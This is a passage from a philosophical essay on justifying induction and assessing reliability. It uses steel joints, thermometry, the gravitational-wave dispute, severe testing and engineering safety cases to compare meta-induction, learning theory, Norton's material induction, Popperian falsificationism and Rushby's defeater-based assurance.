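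One could leave the rival out. Schurz notes that nobody has used such methods and that humans can track only finitely many. The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji suggested including them all, since nearly every method with a single future switch date agrees with ordinary induction about the next case. Schurz answers that this fails if methods can switch many times, because half of them then predict each outcome. He proposes tracking only the basic methods, such as "the strength stays the same". A suitable form of meta-induction can then do nearly as well as any method that switches between them, as long as the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This deals with the rival in the long run but doesn't settle what to expect in January.

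The choice of pool is a wider problem. Schurz has a version of the theorem for growing pools, provided the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially. Sterkenburg's sequel, *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction: The Pool of Strategies* (2019), argues that optimality must withstand such growth to justify anything. Somebody also has to choose the penalty and decide what counts as an event. According to *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026), any procedure for making such choices faces the same question in turn. The regret theorem does not answer that question, though it holds for every pool that meets its conditions.

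### Success in every world of a stated problem

The philosopher Kevin Kelly instead allows assumptions as long as they are explicit. In his theory, an inductive problem consists of a set of possible worlds, a question and a standard of success. A method solves the problem if it meets the standard in all of those worlds.

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether some steel will ever weaken. She assumes that it either keeps its strength forever or weakens on some date, and that her tests will reveal any weakening at once. If she answers "no" until the tests show a drop and "yes" from then on, she will eventually reach the right answer and keep it, whichever possibility is true. Someone who always answers "yes" will be wrong if the steel stays strong. Someone who starts with "yes" and later switches to "no" may have to switch back, and so may change their mind twice, while the engineer changes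 hers at most once. Kelly has used this kind of comparison to defend a preference for simple theories without assuming that the world is simple.

The engineer's method does not guarantee the right answer by any particular date. If the steel weakens in thirty years, she will give the wrong answer for thirty years. She can never know that she has already reached the final answer.

*Statistical learning theory*, the standard mathematical theory of machine learning, does give figures for a finite number of cases. Suppose that before seeing any data, a researcher writes down a set *H* of rules for predicting which joints will break. She then tests *n* joints and finds a rule that fits every result. A rule that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time has at most a probability of (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−ε*n*) of fitting them all. With |*H*| rules in the set, the probability that any such bad rule slips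 through is at most |*H*|e^(−ε*n*). Setting this equal to δ, the risk of error that she will accept, gives

ε = (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / *n*

With one rule and δ = 0.05, this is the familiar 3/*n* for a test without failures. With 1,000 rules it is about 9.9/*n*, so choosing among them takes about three times as much testing as checking one.

This formula applies only to finite sets of rules. For infinite sets, the theory uses the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases for which the set contains a rule to match every possible combination of answers. If there is no largest number, the VC dimension is infinite and no such guarantee exists. The rivals to Hooke's law that add another bracket for each measurement form such a set. The sine waves of every frequency also form one, although each wave has only one adjustable number.

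### A defence of Occam's razor and some doubts

In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2023) uses these results to defend a version of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simpler explanations. To guarantee that she will choose nearly the best rule in a set, a researcher must start with a set of finite VC dimension, and a lower dimension gives a stronger guarantee. She therefore has a reason to express what she already believes as a simple set of rules, even if she doesn't know whether the truth is simple. In a sequel, Sterkenburg (2026) extends the argument to *regularization*, in which a researcher gives up some fit to the data in exchange for simplicity.

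The guarantee covers only part of the error. One can write the total as

error of the chosen rule = error of the best rule in the set + shortfall from the best rule

A simple set of rules keeps the shortfall small but may contain no good rule. Sterkenburg accepts this because no-free-lunch theorems show that every set fails in some situations. He regards the guarantee as advice on how to proceed from existing beliefs, not as a justification of them. The regret theorem has the same structure, with a pool of forecasters instead of a set of rules.

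Sterkenburg's simplicity is also a property of sets of hypotheses, and a set containing a single complicated rule is very small, so it counts as simple. The computer scientist Judea Pearl noted in 1978 that any other set of the same size would have given identical results. The rival law of steel, considered alone, therefore has as good a guarantee as the ordinary law. The theory also assumes that tested and future cases come independently from one distribution, which is what the two engineers disagree about.

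The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski (2025) are more skeptical of the razor. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, they find the word "simplicity" vague and know of no serious foundation for believing that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. This does not refute Sterkenburg, who, as they acknowledge, makes no such claim. Their stronger point is that a researcher need not choose one hypothesis. She could report what follows from every plausible hypothesis that fits the evidence, an approach related to *partial identification* in economics.

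They also stress errors that more data cannot reduce. In July 2025, only 67.1 percent of households responded to the main US labour survey. Asking ten times as many households at the same response rate would not reveal the situation of those who don't answer. To find out, researchers need another kind of data or an assumption about the missing answers. Safety records can have the same gap. If a third of bridge owners never report cracks, a larger survey will only give a more precise figure for the owners who do. Learning theory's guarantees improve with sample size only because they assume that the sample comes from the population of interest.

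### Close to the best, but safe?

Meta-induction meets part of the radical view's challenge, because its defenders can assess a method of choosing among predictions without first assuming that the method works. The proof requires only arithmetic, although anyone who applies it must still trust her records of past events. But it shows only that the method is optimal relative to a pool of prediction methods, and a certifier needs to know how often the joints will fail, which the proof does not establish.

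Even with a good pool of methods, there is a large gap between proving a method best and proving it reliable. For ten methods and ordinary losses, the bound on regret per round falls to 0.0002, the failure probability of the steel joint, only after about 29 million rounds. The tighter logarithmic bound reaches that figure after about 11,500 rounds, but it uses a different scale for the penalty. If the best method in the pool is wrong once in twenty predictions, the forecaster may be wrong about as often, even after more rounds.

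Losses in engineering are also very unequal. Schurz notes that his results extend from predictions to actions, so one could use a weighted mix to decide when to close bridges. Suppose a collapse counts as a loss of 1 and an unnecessary closure as far less. Over 10,000 decisions, a regret bound of 107 then permits as much extra harm as 107 collapses. An authority that closed every bridge at the first doubt might be much safer, but the theorem guarantees only that the mix's total loss will exceed that policy's by no more than 107.

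## The view that laws, instruments and machines support one another

Schurz looked for a single method of prediction that anybody could use in any world. John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks that science has never had a universal method of induction and doesn't need one. If he is right, there is no single selection method whose reliability could be assessed, and no single circular argument to avoid. Instead, people trust many particular laws, instruments and machines, each partly because of the others.

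### Inference without a general rule

A chemist who has melted a few samples of bismuth at 271 °C can infer that all bismuth melts at that temperature. If she melts a few samples of wax, she learns much less about wax in general. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill was puzzled that one instance is sometimes enough for a generalisation while thousands sometimes are not. Norton's *material theory of induction* explains the difference by facts about the subject matter. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally melt at the same temperature, whereas "wax" covers many different mixtures. The fact about elements licenses the inference, without any general rule that what holds for some holds for all. *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* (Norton 2022) classes an inference that relies on a false licensing fact as a fallacy, like a mistake in deductive logic.

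An engineer, for example, can generalise about the stiffness of steel from a few bars, because stiffness depends mainly on the forces between iron atoms, which are much the same in all ordinary steels. Strength also depends on heat treatment and small flaws, so to generalise about strength she needs more bars and has to know how the mill made them.

Norton thinks this removes Hume's problem, which in its modern form arises only when somebody proposes a universal rule of induction and has to justify it. If there are no universal rules, the problem doesn't arise. In a draft chapter of the same book, he argues that using such a rule to justify itself gives it no support, because too many bad rules can be justified in the same way. Besides the counter-inductivist's rule, he mentions Igor Douven's example of scientists who always infer the *worst* explanation of their data and can therefore cite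 their constant failures as evidence that their rule is reliable.

The obvious objection is that the licensing facts need support as well. Chemists had to infer that bismuth is an element, and other facts licensed that inference. John Worrall objected in 2010 that somewhere in this chain people must have taken a first step from particular observations to a general claim, with nothing to license it. Tom Kelly made a similar point about a person about to acquire her first piece of inductive knowledge, who knows only particular facts and so has no general fact to work with. Schurz and his colleague Paul Thorn argued that the licensing facts would have to become more general at each step back.

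Norton concedes that his first account, from 2003, did not deal with this properly. His later answer is that scientists first adopt the fact that licenses an inference as a provisional hypothesis. They must then find evidence for it or give up the inference. The evidence can also come from a neighbouring science and need not rest on anything more general.

His main example is the conservation of energy, which rules out perpetual motion machines. In a lecture in the winter of 1862–63, the physicist Hermann Helmholtz examined clock pendulums, crossbows, steam engines, fermentation and batteries, and found each time that capacity for work lost in one form reappeared in another. Each finding relied on separate experiments, such as James Joule's measurements of how much heat a given amount of work produces. Tracing the grounds for the law therefore leads through most of nineteenth-century physics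 and chemistry, but never to a general principle that nature is uniform. After Einstein equated mass with energy, chemists' evidence for the conservation of mass also supported the conservation of energy, and vice versa.

This support is circular. Norton replies that circularity is harmful only if it produces a contradiction or leaves the facts undetermined, and that critics have to show that it does. Archaeologists, for instance, have used historical records to calibrate radiocarbon dating and radiocarbon dating to correct historical dates. He also argues that competition between rival networks of theories is unstable, because a small advantage in evidence gives one side more facts to reason with, and so further advantages. Dowsers and their critics, for example, argued for four centuries about how dowsing might work and whether it worked at all, until the critics' successes reduced it to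 a pseudoscience.

Norton's account fits disputes in which new evidence can favour one side, but it helps less with the steel that weakens at midnight. It does make the rival law much harder to maintain, because an engineer who puts a date into the strength of steel must also put one into the physics of iron atoms, and then into whatever else depends on those atoms. Norton compares the links in a mature science to steel cables, in contrast to the philosopher W. V. Quine's elastic web of belief, which people can always stretch to fit an awkward observation. But if the rival engineer changes the whole network, the changed network will fit all the evidence so far, and no evidence gathered before midnight will favour either side. Norton's account shows how much she would have to change, but not that the result would be false.

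Another possible objection is that "go back and find support for your hypotheses" is itself a universal rule. Norton could fairly answer that the rule doesn't specify what counts as support, because local facts decide that. But then a certifier has no general procedure for telling whether an engineer has found enough support.

### Instruments before laws

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues in *Why Trust Science?* that scientists could not have had good grounds for any general law unless their measures, devices and procedures were already reliable. To test Hooke's law, for example, somebody needed a trustworthy way of measuring force and stretch. A strain gauge can be good or bad at its job, although it is not a statement and so cannot be true or false. Cartwright therefore questions the radical view's order, in which people first accept laws and then use them to call things reliable.

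She adds that no observation is evidence for a law by itself. In 2002, physicists studying high-temperature superconductors found a kink in their measurements of electrons that light had knocked out of the material. One camp attributed superconductivity to vibrations in the crystal and the other to magnetism. Both camps accepted the data, and each claimed that the data confirmed its own theory and contradicted the other's. The philosopher Mariam Thalos similarly argues that showing a quantity can be measured on a given scale comes before theorising about it, though not always earlier in time.

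If Cartwright is right, "reliable" cannot simply mean "reliable according to accepted laws", because people needed reliable instruments to find the laws. A defender of the radical view could reply that the first instrument makers already had a selection method, because they expected tomorrow's ruler to match today's. That is true, but an expectation about one ruler is a much weaker assumption than a law of nature, and they could check the ruler against others. The reply is therefore enough to support the claim that every assessment assumes something about unobserved cases, but not that it assumes general laws.

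In *Reliability Trumps Truth*, Cartwright (2024) holds that reliability is always reliability for some purpose, and warns against detaching a result from the work that supports it. For example, the Black–Scholes formula for pricing financial options assumes that the logarithms of future prices follow a bell curve. This assumption is often roughly right but sometimes badly wrong, and she argues that traders used the formula where it was not reliable. The calculation for the steel joint also depends on a bell curve, and an engineer who copies the figure of 2 in 10,000 into another report without mentioning that assumption makes the mistake Cartwright warns against.

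The engineers of the Vajont dam in the Italian Alps relied on a well-supported principle that flaws in the region's limestone are visible on the surface. They saw no worrying flaws and thought an in-depth geological study unnecessary, although local people knew of large landslides further up the valley. In 1963 a mass of limestone slid into the reservoir and pushed a wave over the dam, destroying the town below. The dam withstood the impact. The engineers had asked whether it would stand, and had assumed that if it did, the people in the valley would be safe.

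Cartwright and four colleagues developed these ideas in a 2022 book, *The Tangle of Science*. According to Alexandrova's review, they think a network of scientific products tends to be reliable if it contains many different kinds of thing, if these bear on one another and on the purpose at hand, and if they are also used in distant fields. A set of beliefs that all come from one source and connect only at the centre, like the spokes of a bicycle wheel, would be circular and closed. They admit that even a good network can fail if nature does not behave as expected. Alexandrova, who is mostly sympathetic, objects that the book ignores the many published results that other researchers have failed to reproduce. A network of such results could look rich and varied and still be unsound.

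### Checking thermometers with thermometers

The history of the thermometer shows how people can build such a network when they have almost nothing to start from. The philosopher Hasok Chang told it in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*, and NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book from New York University, includes many of the original measurements. Chang calls the difficulty the *problem of nomic measurement*:

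1. Someone wants to know a quantity *X*, such as temperature, which nobody can observe directly.
2. She observes another quantity *Y* instead, such as the height of a column of mercury.
3. To get from one to the other, she needs a law, *X* = *f*(*Y*).
4. To test that law, she needs values of *X* as well as *Y*, and she has no way to get them without a thermometer.

The engineer who uses a strain gauge and Hooke's law to find the stress in a joint faces the same difficulty. It had practical consequences for thermometers. Makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water on each instrument and divided the distance between them into equal degrees, but different liquids then gave different readings:

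| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 0 °C | 0 °C |
| 25 °C | 22 °C | 5 °C |
| 50 °C | 44 °C | 26 °C |
| 75 °C | 70 °C | 57 °C |
| 100 °C | 100 °C | 100 °C |

Even the boiling point took work to establish. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes how the Genevan naturalist Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then did not boil until it reached 112.2 °C.

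De Luc also tried to find out which liquid gave the correct temperature. He mixed known amounts of hot and cold water, calculated the temperature of the mixture, and compared the result with thermometer readings. On a scale where water boils at 80 degrees, a mixture calculated to be at 40 read 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on an alcohol one and 19.2 on a water one, so mercury came closest. But the calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, which the chemist John Dalton denied in 1808. Settling that question would have required a thermometer that could already be trusted.

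In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, without deciding which type showed the true temperature. This requirement rests on what Chang calls the *principle of single value*, that a real physical quantity cannot have two values in the same situation. Mercury thermometers failed the test because different kinds of glass expand differently. When an air thermometer showed 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass showed 360.5 °C and one made of ordinary glass showed 354 °C. Regnault then filled air thermometers with air at different densities, and up to about 340 °C they never differed by more than 0.3 °C.

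He used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometers to correct for the air in the connecting tubes. This did little harm because the tubes held little air and mercury thermometers differ little at moderate temperatures. He was also testing whether the final readings agreed, and a serious error in the corrections would probably have made them disagree.

The agreement did not show that air thermometers are right. If every air thermometer shows *g*(*T*) when the true temperature is *T*, where *g* is some distorted scale, they will agree perfectly whatever *g* is. Regnault's test could reveal whether a reading depended on anything besides temperature, such as the glass or the density of the air, but not whether the degrees were evenly spaced. If two types of thermometer had both passed but disagreed with each other, the test would have given no grounds for choosing between them.

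### A circular check that can fail

Regnault used thermometers to check thermometers, much as Roxanne used her fuel gauge to check itself. But Regnault's test could fail, and mercury thermometers did fail it, whereas Roxanne would have counted all ten of her readings as correct whether or not the gauge worked.

Suppose that the errors of an unsuitable type of thermometer are spread evenly and independently between −3 and +3 °C. Two such thermometers will agree to within 0.3 °C about one time in ten. If two thermometers of a suitable type nearly always agree that closely, then one agreement multiplies the odds that the type is suitable by about ten. A check provides stronger evidence when a bad instrument is less likely to pass it, and a bad instrument can be unlikely to pass even a circular check.

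A check on steel can also be unable to fail. Suppose an engineer worries that all steel will lose half its stiffness at midnight. In the morning she puts a bar in a testing machine, which stretches the bar and works out the force from the movement of a steel spring. If all steel has softened, the same stretch of the bar takes half the force. But half the force moves the softened spring as far as the full force used to:

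(½*F*) / (½*k*) = *F* / *k*

where *F* is the old force and *k* the old stiffness of the spring. The machine therefore reports the usual stiffness, and the engineer goes home reassured. If she had hung a known weight from the bar instead, it would have stretched twice as far as before. Both checks rely on assumptions, but the second does not rely on the assumption that she doubts.

A certifier can check a gauge against other gauges, weights and clocks without first justifying a general method of choosing hypotheses. But she needs some idea of how each instrument could go wrong, so that she can pick others that would not go wrong in the same way. That idea usually comes from accepted laws, which she can test with other instruments.

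### Weber's gravitational waves

The sociologist Harry Collins argued that such checks cannot settle a dispute when nobody knows what the right result is. Scientists would have to judge the instrument by whether its results are correct, and the results by whether the instrument is good. Collins called this circle the *experimenters' regress*. He held that no formal criterion breaks it, and that scientists end such disputes by negotiation, in which careers and other interests play a part.

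Collins's strongest case is that of Joseph Weber, an American physicist who announced around 1970 that he had detected gravitational waves. Six other experiments found none, which could mean that Weber was wrong or that their detectors were not good enough. Physicists usually calibrate a detector by giving it a substitute signal that they understand. Collins objected that this presupposes that the substitute resembles a real gravitational wave, and nobody had yet observed one.

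Allan Franklin, a physicist who turned to the philosophy of science, disagrees. *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which he co-wrote for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives his side of the argument. Weber's critics fed pulses of sound with a known energy into their detectors and picked them up. Weber could not detect such pulses, and neither could the critics when they used his method of analysis. Weber suggested that real gravitational waves might come in longer pulses, which his method would catch better. The critics then searched for longer pulses and applied his method to their own data, and still found nothing. They had exchanged data and computer programs to check one another's results. Weber admitted that a programming error had produced false coincidences between his two detectors, and he had also reported coincidences between data recorded four hours apart.

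That last mistake is especially damaging, because no wave could have caused those coincidences. Weber's procedure had found a signal where there couldn't be one, and his critics could show this without knowing what a gravitational wave looks like. Franklin's reply is convincing for this case, though he grants that no formal rule governed the verdict, such as a number of errors at which a result loses its credibility. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, he also calls the case atypical, since physicists usually have a substitute signal that nobody disputes. (In 2015 physicists did detect gravitational waves, far weaker than those Weber had reported.)

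Collins himself described a case in which the circle was "readily broken". A physicist struggled for a long time to build copies of a type of laser, but nobody had to debate whether a copy worked, because a working one could vaporise concrete.

### Consistent but wrong

People can adjust their theories and instruments to one another until everything fits and still be wrong. Einstein and the Dutch physicist Wander de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron and stopped looking for errors when they got the value of 1 that their theory predicted. Others repeated the experiment many times and eventually agreed on a different value.

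The sociologist Andrew Pickering saw such adjustment as the essence of a successful experiment, in which an apparatus, a theory of the apparatus and a theory of the phenomenon come to support one another. His example was Giacomo Morpurgo, who was looking for particles with a third or two thirds of the electron's charge. At first Morpurgo measured charges of every size, which didn't fit any theory he was willing to consider. He moved the plates of his apparatus further apart, found only whole charges, and concluded that the apparatus now worked. But another physicist, William Fairbank, reported fractional charges from a different apparatus. Both men had achieved mutual support, but they couldn't both be right. Franklin points out that Morpurgo had a better reason for trusting his later results, because experimenters had been finding whole charges for decades and an instrument that could not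 reproduce them was evidently faulty.

Thermometry has a milder example. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an electrical thermometer, which he had compared with an air thermometer, and got −40.5 °C. According to NYU's notes, six alcohol thermometers agreed with this to within half a degree. The modern value is about −38.8 °C, so all the readings were off by more than a degree.

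Isaac (2019) argues in *Epistemic loops and measurement realism* that numerical agreement is nevertheless strong evidence of something real. Scientists cannot change the distance between 354 and 360.5 to keep their results consistent, as they can redraw a classification, such as when they decided that Pluto was not a planet. If repeated measurements come closer together, or different methods arrive at the same number, the world must have been stable enough to allow it. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin calculated the number of particles in a standard amount of substance from the random jiggling of tiny grains in a fluid. Robert Millikan calculated it from the charge on oil drops, for which the same jiggling was only a nuisance. Their results were similar, and by 2014 physicists knew the number to about nine digits.

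Isaac concludes only that such agreement establishes fixed points in the world, whatever theory people use to describe them. It does not provide the same support for the theory that matter consists of particles, because all the methods assumed that theory. The testing machine with the steel spring has a similar weakness, since the bar and the spring are made of the same material. Comparing methods that share an assumption or a material may not expose an error in it, though it can expose errors in the parts that differ.

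A machine's failure can expose errors in a network of laws, instruments and machines even when the engineers who rely on it all agree. If a laser meant to cut concrete leaves it intact, their agreement doesn't change the result. This makes a false network much harder to maintain if people keep using it to build things, but not impossible, because a machine can work even though the theory behind it is wrong. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to release, used their theory to produce the gas now called oxygen and to turn metal ores back into metal. A certifier may not mind that a theory is false if the machine works, but she has to ask whether it will keep working in conditions that nobody has tried.

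Failures also have to be frequent enough for somebody to notice. The builder of a laser that doesn't work finds out on the first day. A bridge with 100 steel joints has a 98 percent chance of surviving its highest load if each joint fails with a probability of 2 in 10,000, and an 82 percent chance if that probability is ten times higher. One bridge's survival is therefore poor evidence about which probability is right.

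## The view that a safety claim is a conjecture that has survived testing

Karl Popper based his theory of knowledge on the idea that tests can refute a general claim but cannot prove it. Even if every joint tested so far has held at 300 MPa, the next one may break, and a single joint that breaks at that stress refutes the claim that they all hold. Popper concluded that nobody can show a law of nature to be true, reliable or even probable. In his view, people guess a law, try hard to refute it, and keep it for as long as it survives. He called laws that survive severe tests *corroborated*, and insisted that corroboration only reports past performance.

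If Popper is right, engineers need not validate their laws before they assess a bridge, because nobody can validate a law. The claim that the bridge is safe is also a conjecture. It is true or false regardless of what anyone believes, and an engineer who has tried and failed to refute it may act on it without promising that the bridge will stand.

The philosopher David Miller defends the most uncompromising version of this position. His *Critical Rationalism in Theory and Practice* (2007) denies that arguments can justify a belief to any degree. If somebody asks "Why do you think that?", he recommends answering "What is wrong with thinking that?" He also treats circularity differently from the defenders of induction. Suppose a physicist uses a mercury thermometer to test the law that heated metals expand in proportion to temperature. If the result agrees with the law, the argument for the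 law is circular, because the thermometer relies on it. If the result conflicts with the law, something must be wrong with the assumptions behind the test, even though the law is one of them. A circular test can therefore refute a law that it could never confirm. This possibility of refutation does not help with the steel-spring testing machine, which never produces a conflict.

### Acting on a law tomorrow

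Salmon's *Rational Prediction* (1981) argued that Popper's account fails when people have to act on predictions. To predict how a joint will behave next month, an engineer needs a general law as a premise, but countless unrefuted laws give incompatible predictions. If a law's good record is a reason to expect it to succeed next month, Popper is relying on the induction he rejected. Otherwise, the engineer has no grounds for designing with the best-tested law rather than another.

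Popper had replied that we should not "rely" on any theory, but should *prefer* the best-tested one as a basis for action, because nothing is more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion. His follower John Watkins added that a person who must choose has "nothing else to go on". Salmon pointed out that she could flip a coin, or choose the hypothesis with fewer letters. If Watkins meant nothing else *rational*, he was assuming what he had to show. Salmon also said that if no method of prediction is more rational than any other, one can defend belief in fortune cookies by saying that nothing is more rational.

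The difficulty is worse for the ordinary law of steel and its rival, because we cannot even choose between them by preferring the best-tested law.

Miller (2014), in *Some Hard Questions for Critical Rationalism*, replies that the objection wrongly assumes people act *on the basis of* theories, a mistake for which he partly blames Popper's own writings. Instead, people think of proposals, such as a design for a beam, and use theories to eliminate the bad ones, just as they use experiments to eliminate bad theories. Until something refutes a law, the engineer accepts it as a guess about the world both today and tomorrow, so she never has to infer from its past success that it will succeed tomorrow.

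This is a fair description of much design work, and it is consistent. But an engineer who accepts the ordinary law will reject strengthening the joints before New Year as a waste of money, while one who accepts the rival law will reject leaving them alone. Miller gives neither engineer a reason for starting with her law, and he would say that neither needs one. Other students of Popper are divided. Frederick (2020), in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*, finds Popper's advice about action inconsistent with his rejection of induction, but thinks that a purely negative solution can be found, like the one Popper gave for induction. Schramm, in *Methodological Objectivism and Critical Rationalist 'Induction'*, argues that critical rationalism either offers no solution to the problem of induction or is itself a form of induction, with Miller as his example of the first.

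Miller acknowledges that his view also has trouble explaining why people prefer treatments that usually work. Suppose that aspirin cures 99 percent of headaches and macaroons made with mackerel and marmalade cure 2 percent. Nearly everybody would take the aspirin, but today's headache may be among the 2 percent that the macaroons cure, and Miller holds that frequencies do not allow anyone to predict a single case. He tries to explain the preference through insurance. A traveller could in principle insure against losing a suitcase or against *not* losing it. The first policy is cheaper because most suitcases arrive, so a prudent traveller buys it and then plans as if the suitcase will arrive. Miller admitted to "grave doubts" about this explanation and asked his audience to tell him what was wrong with it.

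One problem is that the insurer sets the premium by expecting future losses to resemble past ones, so the induction is still made, but by the insurer. The gap matters a great deal for safety, because Miller's account cannot yet handle frequencies such as the engineer's figure of 2 in 10,000.

### Tests that a false claim would fail

Deborah Mayo, an American philosopher of statistics, keeps Popper's emphasis on severe tests but thinks that passing one can support a claim. Mayo (2006) harshly criticises Popper's followers. One of them, Alan Musgrave, concedes that his defence of critical rationalism is circular and that people could defend principles he considers "crazy" in the same way. Mayo adds that the rule of accepting the best-tested hypothesis is not well tested. She considers it demonstrably unreliable, because the best-tested hypothesis so far may have faced only weak tests.

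In Mayo's account, data support a claim only if the claim has passed a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. Roxanne's ten checks of her fuel gauge don't meet this standard, so they don't support the claim that the gauge is reliable.

The probability of failing such a test usually comes from a statistical model. Suppose an engineer wants to show that the mean strength of a large stock of joints is above 440 MPa. She breaks 36 joints and finds an average of 450 MPa. If strengths vary independently, with a standard deviation of 30 MPa, the average of 36 joints has a standard deviation of 30/√36 = 5 MPa. If the true mean were only 440 MPa, her average would be two standard deviations above it. An average at least that high would occur about 2 percent of the time, so the claim has passed a test that it would have had about a 98 percent chance of failing.

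Now suppose that the joints came from four furnace loads, nine from each, and that strengths within a load have a correlation of 0.5. The standard deviation of the average becomes

5 × √(1 + 8 × 0.5) ≈ 11.2 MPa

Her result is then only 0.9 standard deviations above 440 MPa, and a stock with that mean would produce a result at least as high 19 percent of the time. The same measurements therefore provide a much less severe test.

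Mayo's remedy, which she worked out with the econometrician Aris Spanos, is to test the model's assumptions separately. The engineer can use the same 36 joints to test whether strengths are independent. If they are, the averages of the four loads should have a standard deviation of about 10 MPa, whatever the true mean is. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 22 MPa. If she rejects independence when the standard deviation is above 16 MPa, she will wrongly reject it 5 percent of the time. She will also miss a correlation of 0.5 about one time in three, because four loads are too few for a severe test.

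This check also relies on a model, since it assumes a bell curve and treats the loads as independent. The engineer can test those assumptions in turn. Mayo thinks people learn by looking for specific errors one at a time, without first having to justify induction in general.

None of this rules out the rival law that steel weakens at midnight, because no test in December severely tests a claim about January. Gardiner (2022) and a co-author interpret Mayo's requirement through the theory of *relevant alternatives*, which says that knowing something requires being able to rule out the relevant ways of being wrong, but not every conceivable one. An engineer could then reasonably ignore the rival law as too far-fetched to be relevant, but she considers it far-fetched because of the physics she already accepts. Severe testing thus reduces her dependence on a selection method, but she still needs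 one to decide which errors to test for.

### How engineers build a safety case

Safety engineers have developed a similar practice of looking for errors. In the 1970s a British committee on workplace safety found that detailed rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect. Britain therefore began to require operators to assess their own risks and set out their reasoning in a safety case (Graydon and Holloway, 2016, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*). Safety cases are now common in the oil, rail and defence industries, and developers of frontier AI have begun to write them too.

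The general form is an assurance case, which supports a main claim with smaller claims and each of those with evidence. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, gives a deliberately tiny example for software:

- **Main claim:** the software is correct.
- **Subclaim:** its developers have tested it adequately. The evidence is the test results and a description of how they chose the tests.
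- **Subclaim:** the installed software is the software they tested. The evidence is the record of versions.

Each step also needs a written explanation of why the material below it is enough to support the claim above it.

Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, separates two kinds of doubt that can remain about such a case. One concerns what people know of the system and its surroundings, and the other concerns how they reason from that knowledge. He thinks computers can largely remove doubts about the reasoning, but a computer can check only that a conclusion follows from its premises. Rushby has used one to verify a proof of the existence of God, and he expects most readers to respond by examining the premises closely.

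In the calculation for the steel joint, the step from the means and standard deviations to 2 in 10,000 is reasoning, while Hooke's law, the bell curve and the independence of load and strength are knowledge. When an argument rests on a premise of the second kind, Rushby suggests recording it under a rule equivalent to "because an expert says so", with the expert's reasons attached. He would like to break such judgements into smaller claims, but expects that it will be harder to show that the knowledge is *complete*, for instance that nobody has missed a hazard, than to show that it is correct.

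On the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, faulty activation of the MCAS software, which could automatically push the nose down, contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. As far as Rushby knows, the software met its requirements, and the flaws were in the requirements.

### Looking for defeaters

Rushby takes his standard for a good case from philosophers' attempts to define knowledge. In one of Bertrand Russell's examples, Alice looks at a clock that reads two. It is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, yet she doesn't seem to know the time. The fact that the clock has stopped is a *defeater*, because learning it would take away her reason for the belief. Rushby calls a case *indefeasible* if no new information would make its assessors change their minds or, more realistically, if they cannot imagine any that would.

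Reviewers can therefore attack a case by searching for defeaters, which also counteracts its writers' tendency to look only for confirmation. Suppose the claim is that a batch of joints will hold in winter, and the evidence is a test in a warm laboratory. A reviewer could *rebut* the claim with a joint from the batch that broke last winter. She could *undercut* the inference by pointing out that some steels become brittle in the cold, so a warm test does not show how the joints will behave in winter. Or she could *undermine* the evidence by finding that someone set up the testing machine wrongly. The developers must answer each defeater or change the case, and Rushby wants them to keep a record of the exchange.

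He accepts that evidence is always partial, and he suggests weighing it by how well it separates a claim *C* from its negation. One measure of the weight of evidence *E* is

[P(*E* | *C*) − P(*E* | not *C*)] / [P(*E* | *C*) + P(*E* | not *C*)]

If a good system passes a test 90 percent of the time and a bad one passes it 10 percent of the time, the test scores 0.8. If the bad system passes 80 percent of the time instead, the score drops to about 0.06. Like Mayo, Rushby gives little credit for passing a test that a false claim would also pass. He concedes that credible values for these probabilities are hard to find, so in practice skilled people judge whether the evidence is strong enough.

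Rushby is stricter about reasoning, in which he wants no gaps. "We have dealt with every hazard on our list, so the system is safe" has a gap, because the list may be incomplete. Rushby adds the premise that the list is complete and asks for evidence, such as how the analysts searched and how well their method has worked before. Critics object that no list of conditions is ever complete. For example, a metal bar expands in proportion to its temperature unless something rigid encases it, or somebody is hammering one end flat, and so on without limit. Rushby replies that a strict argument at least forces its writers to commit to a definite list and announce that "this is where we make our stand".

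The criterion cannot be quite as demanding as it sounds, because anyone can imagine the joints breaking in January, and that news would overturn the case. Rushby allows developers to dismiss "nuisance" defeaters that they have already considered or can defeat in turn. They would have to appeal to accepted physics to dismiss the rival law of steel. The criterion also depends on what the assessors can imagine. Before 1982, a team might have honestly declared that nothing could stop all four engines of a 747 at once, because nobody on it had thought of volcanic ash.

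### Counting the doubts that remain

Some engineers want to judge how much confidence a safety case deserves by the doubts it has survived. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who wrote in 1620 that merely listing favourable instances leads to hasty conclusions. Graydon (2016) traces its later history in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen illustrated the idea with Karl von Frisch's experiments on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch put sugar water on blue cardboard, saw the bees return to it, and then varied the cardboard's shape and smell to test whether something other than colour was guiding them.

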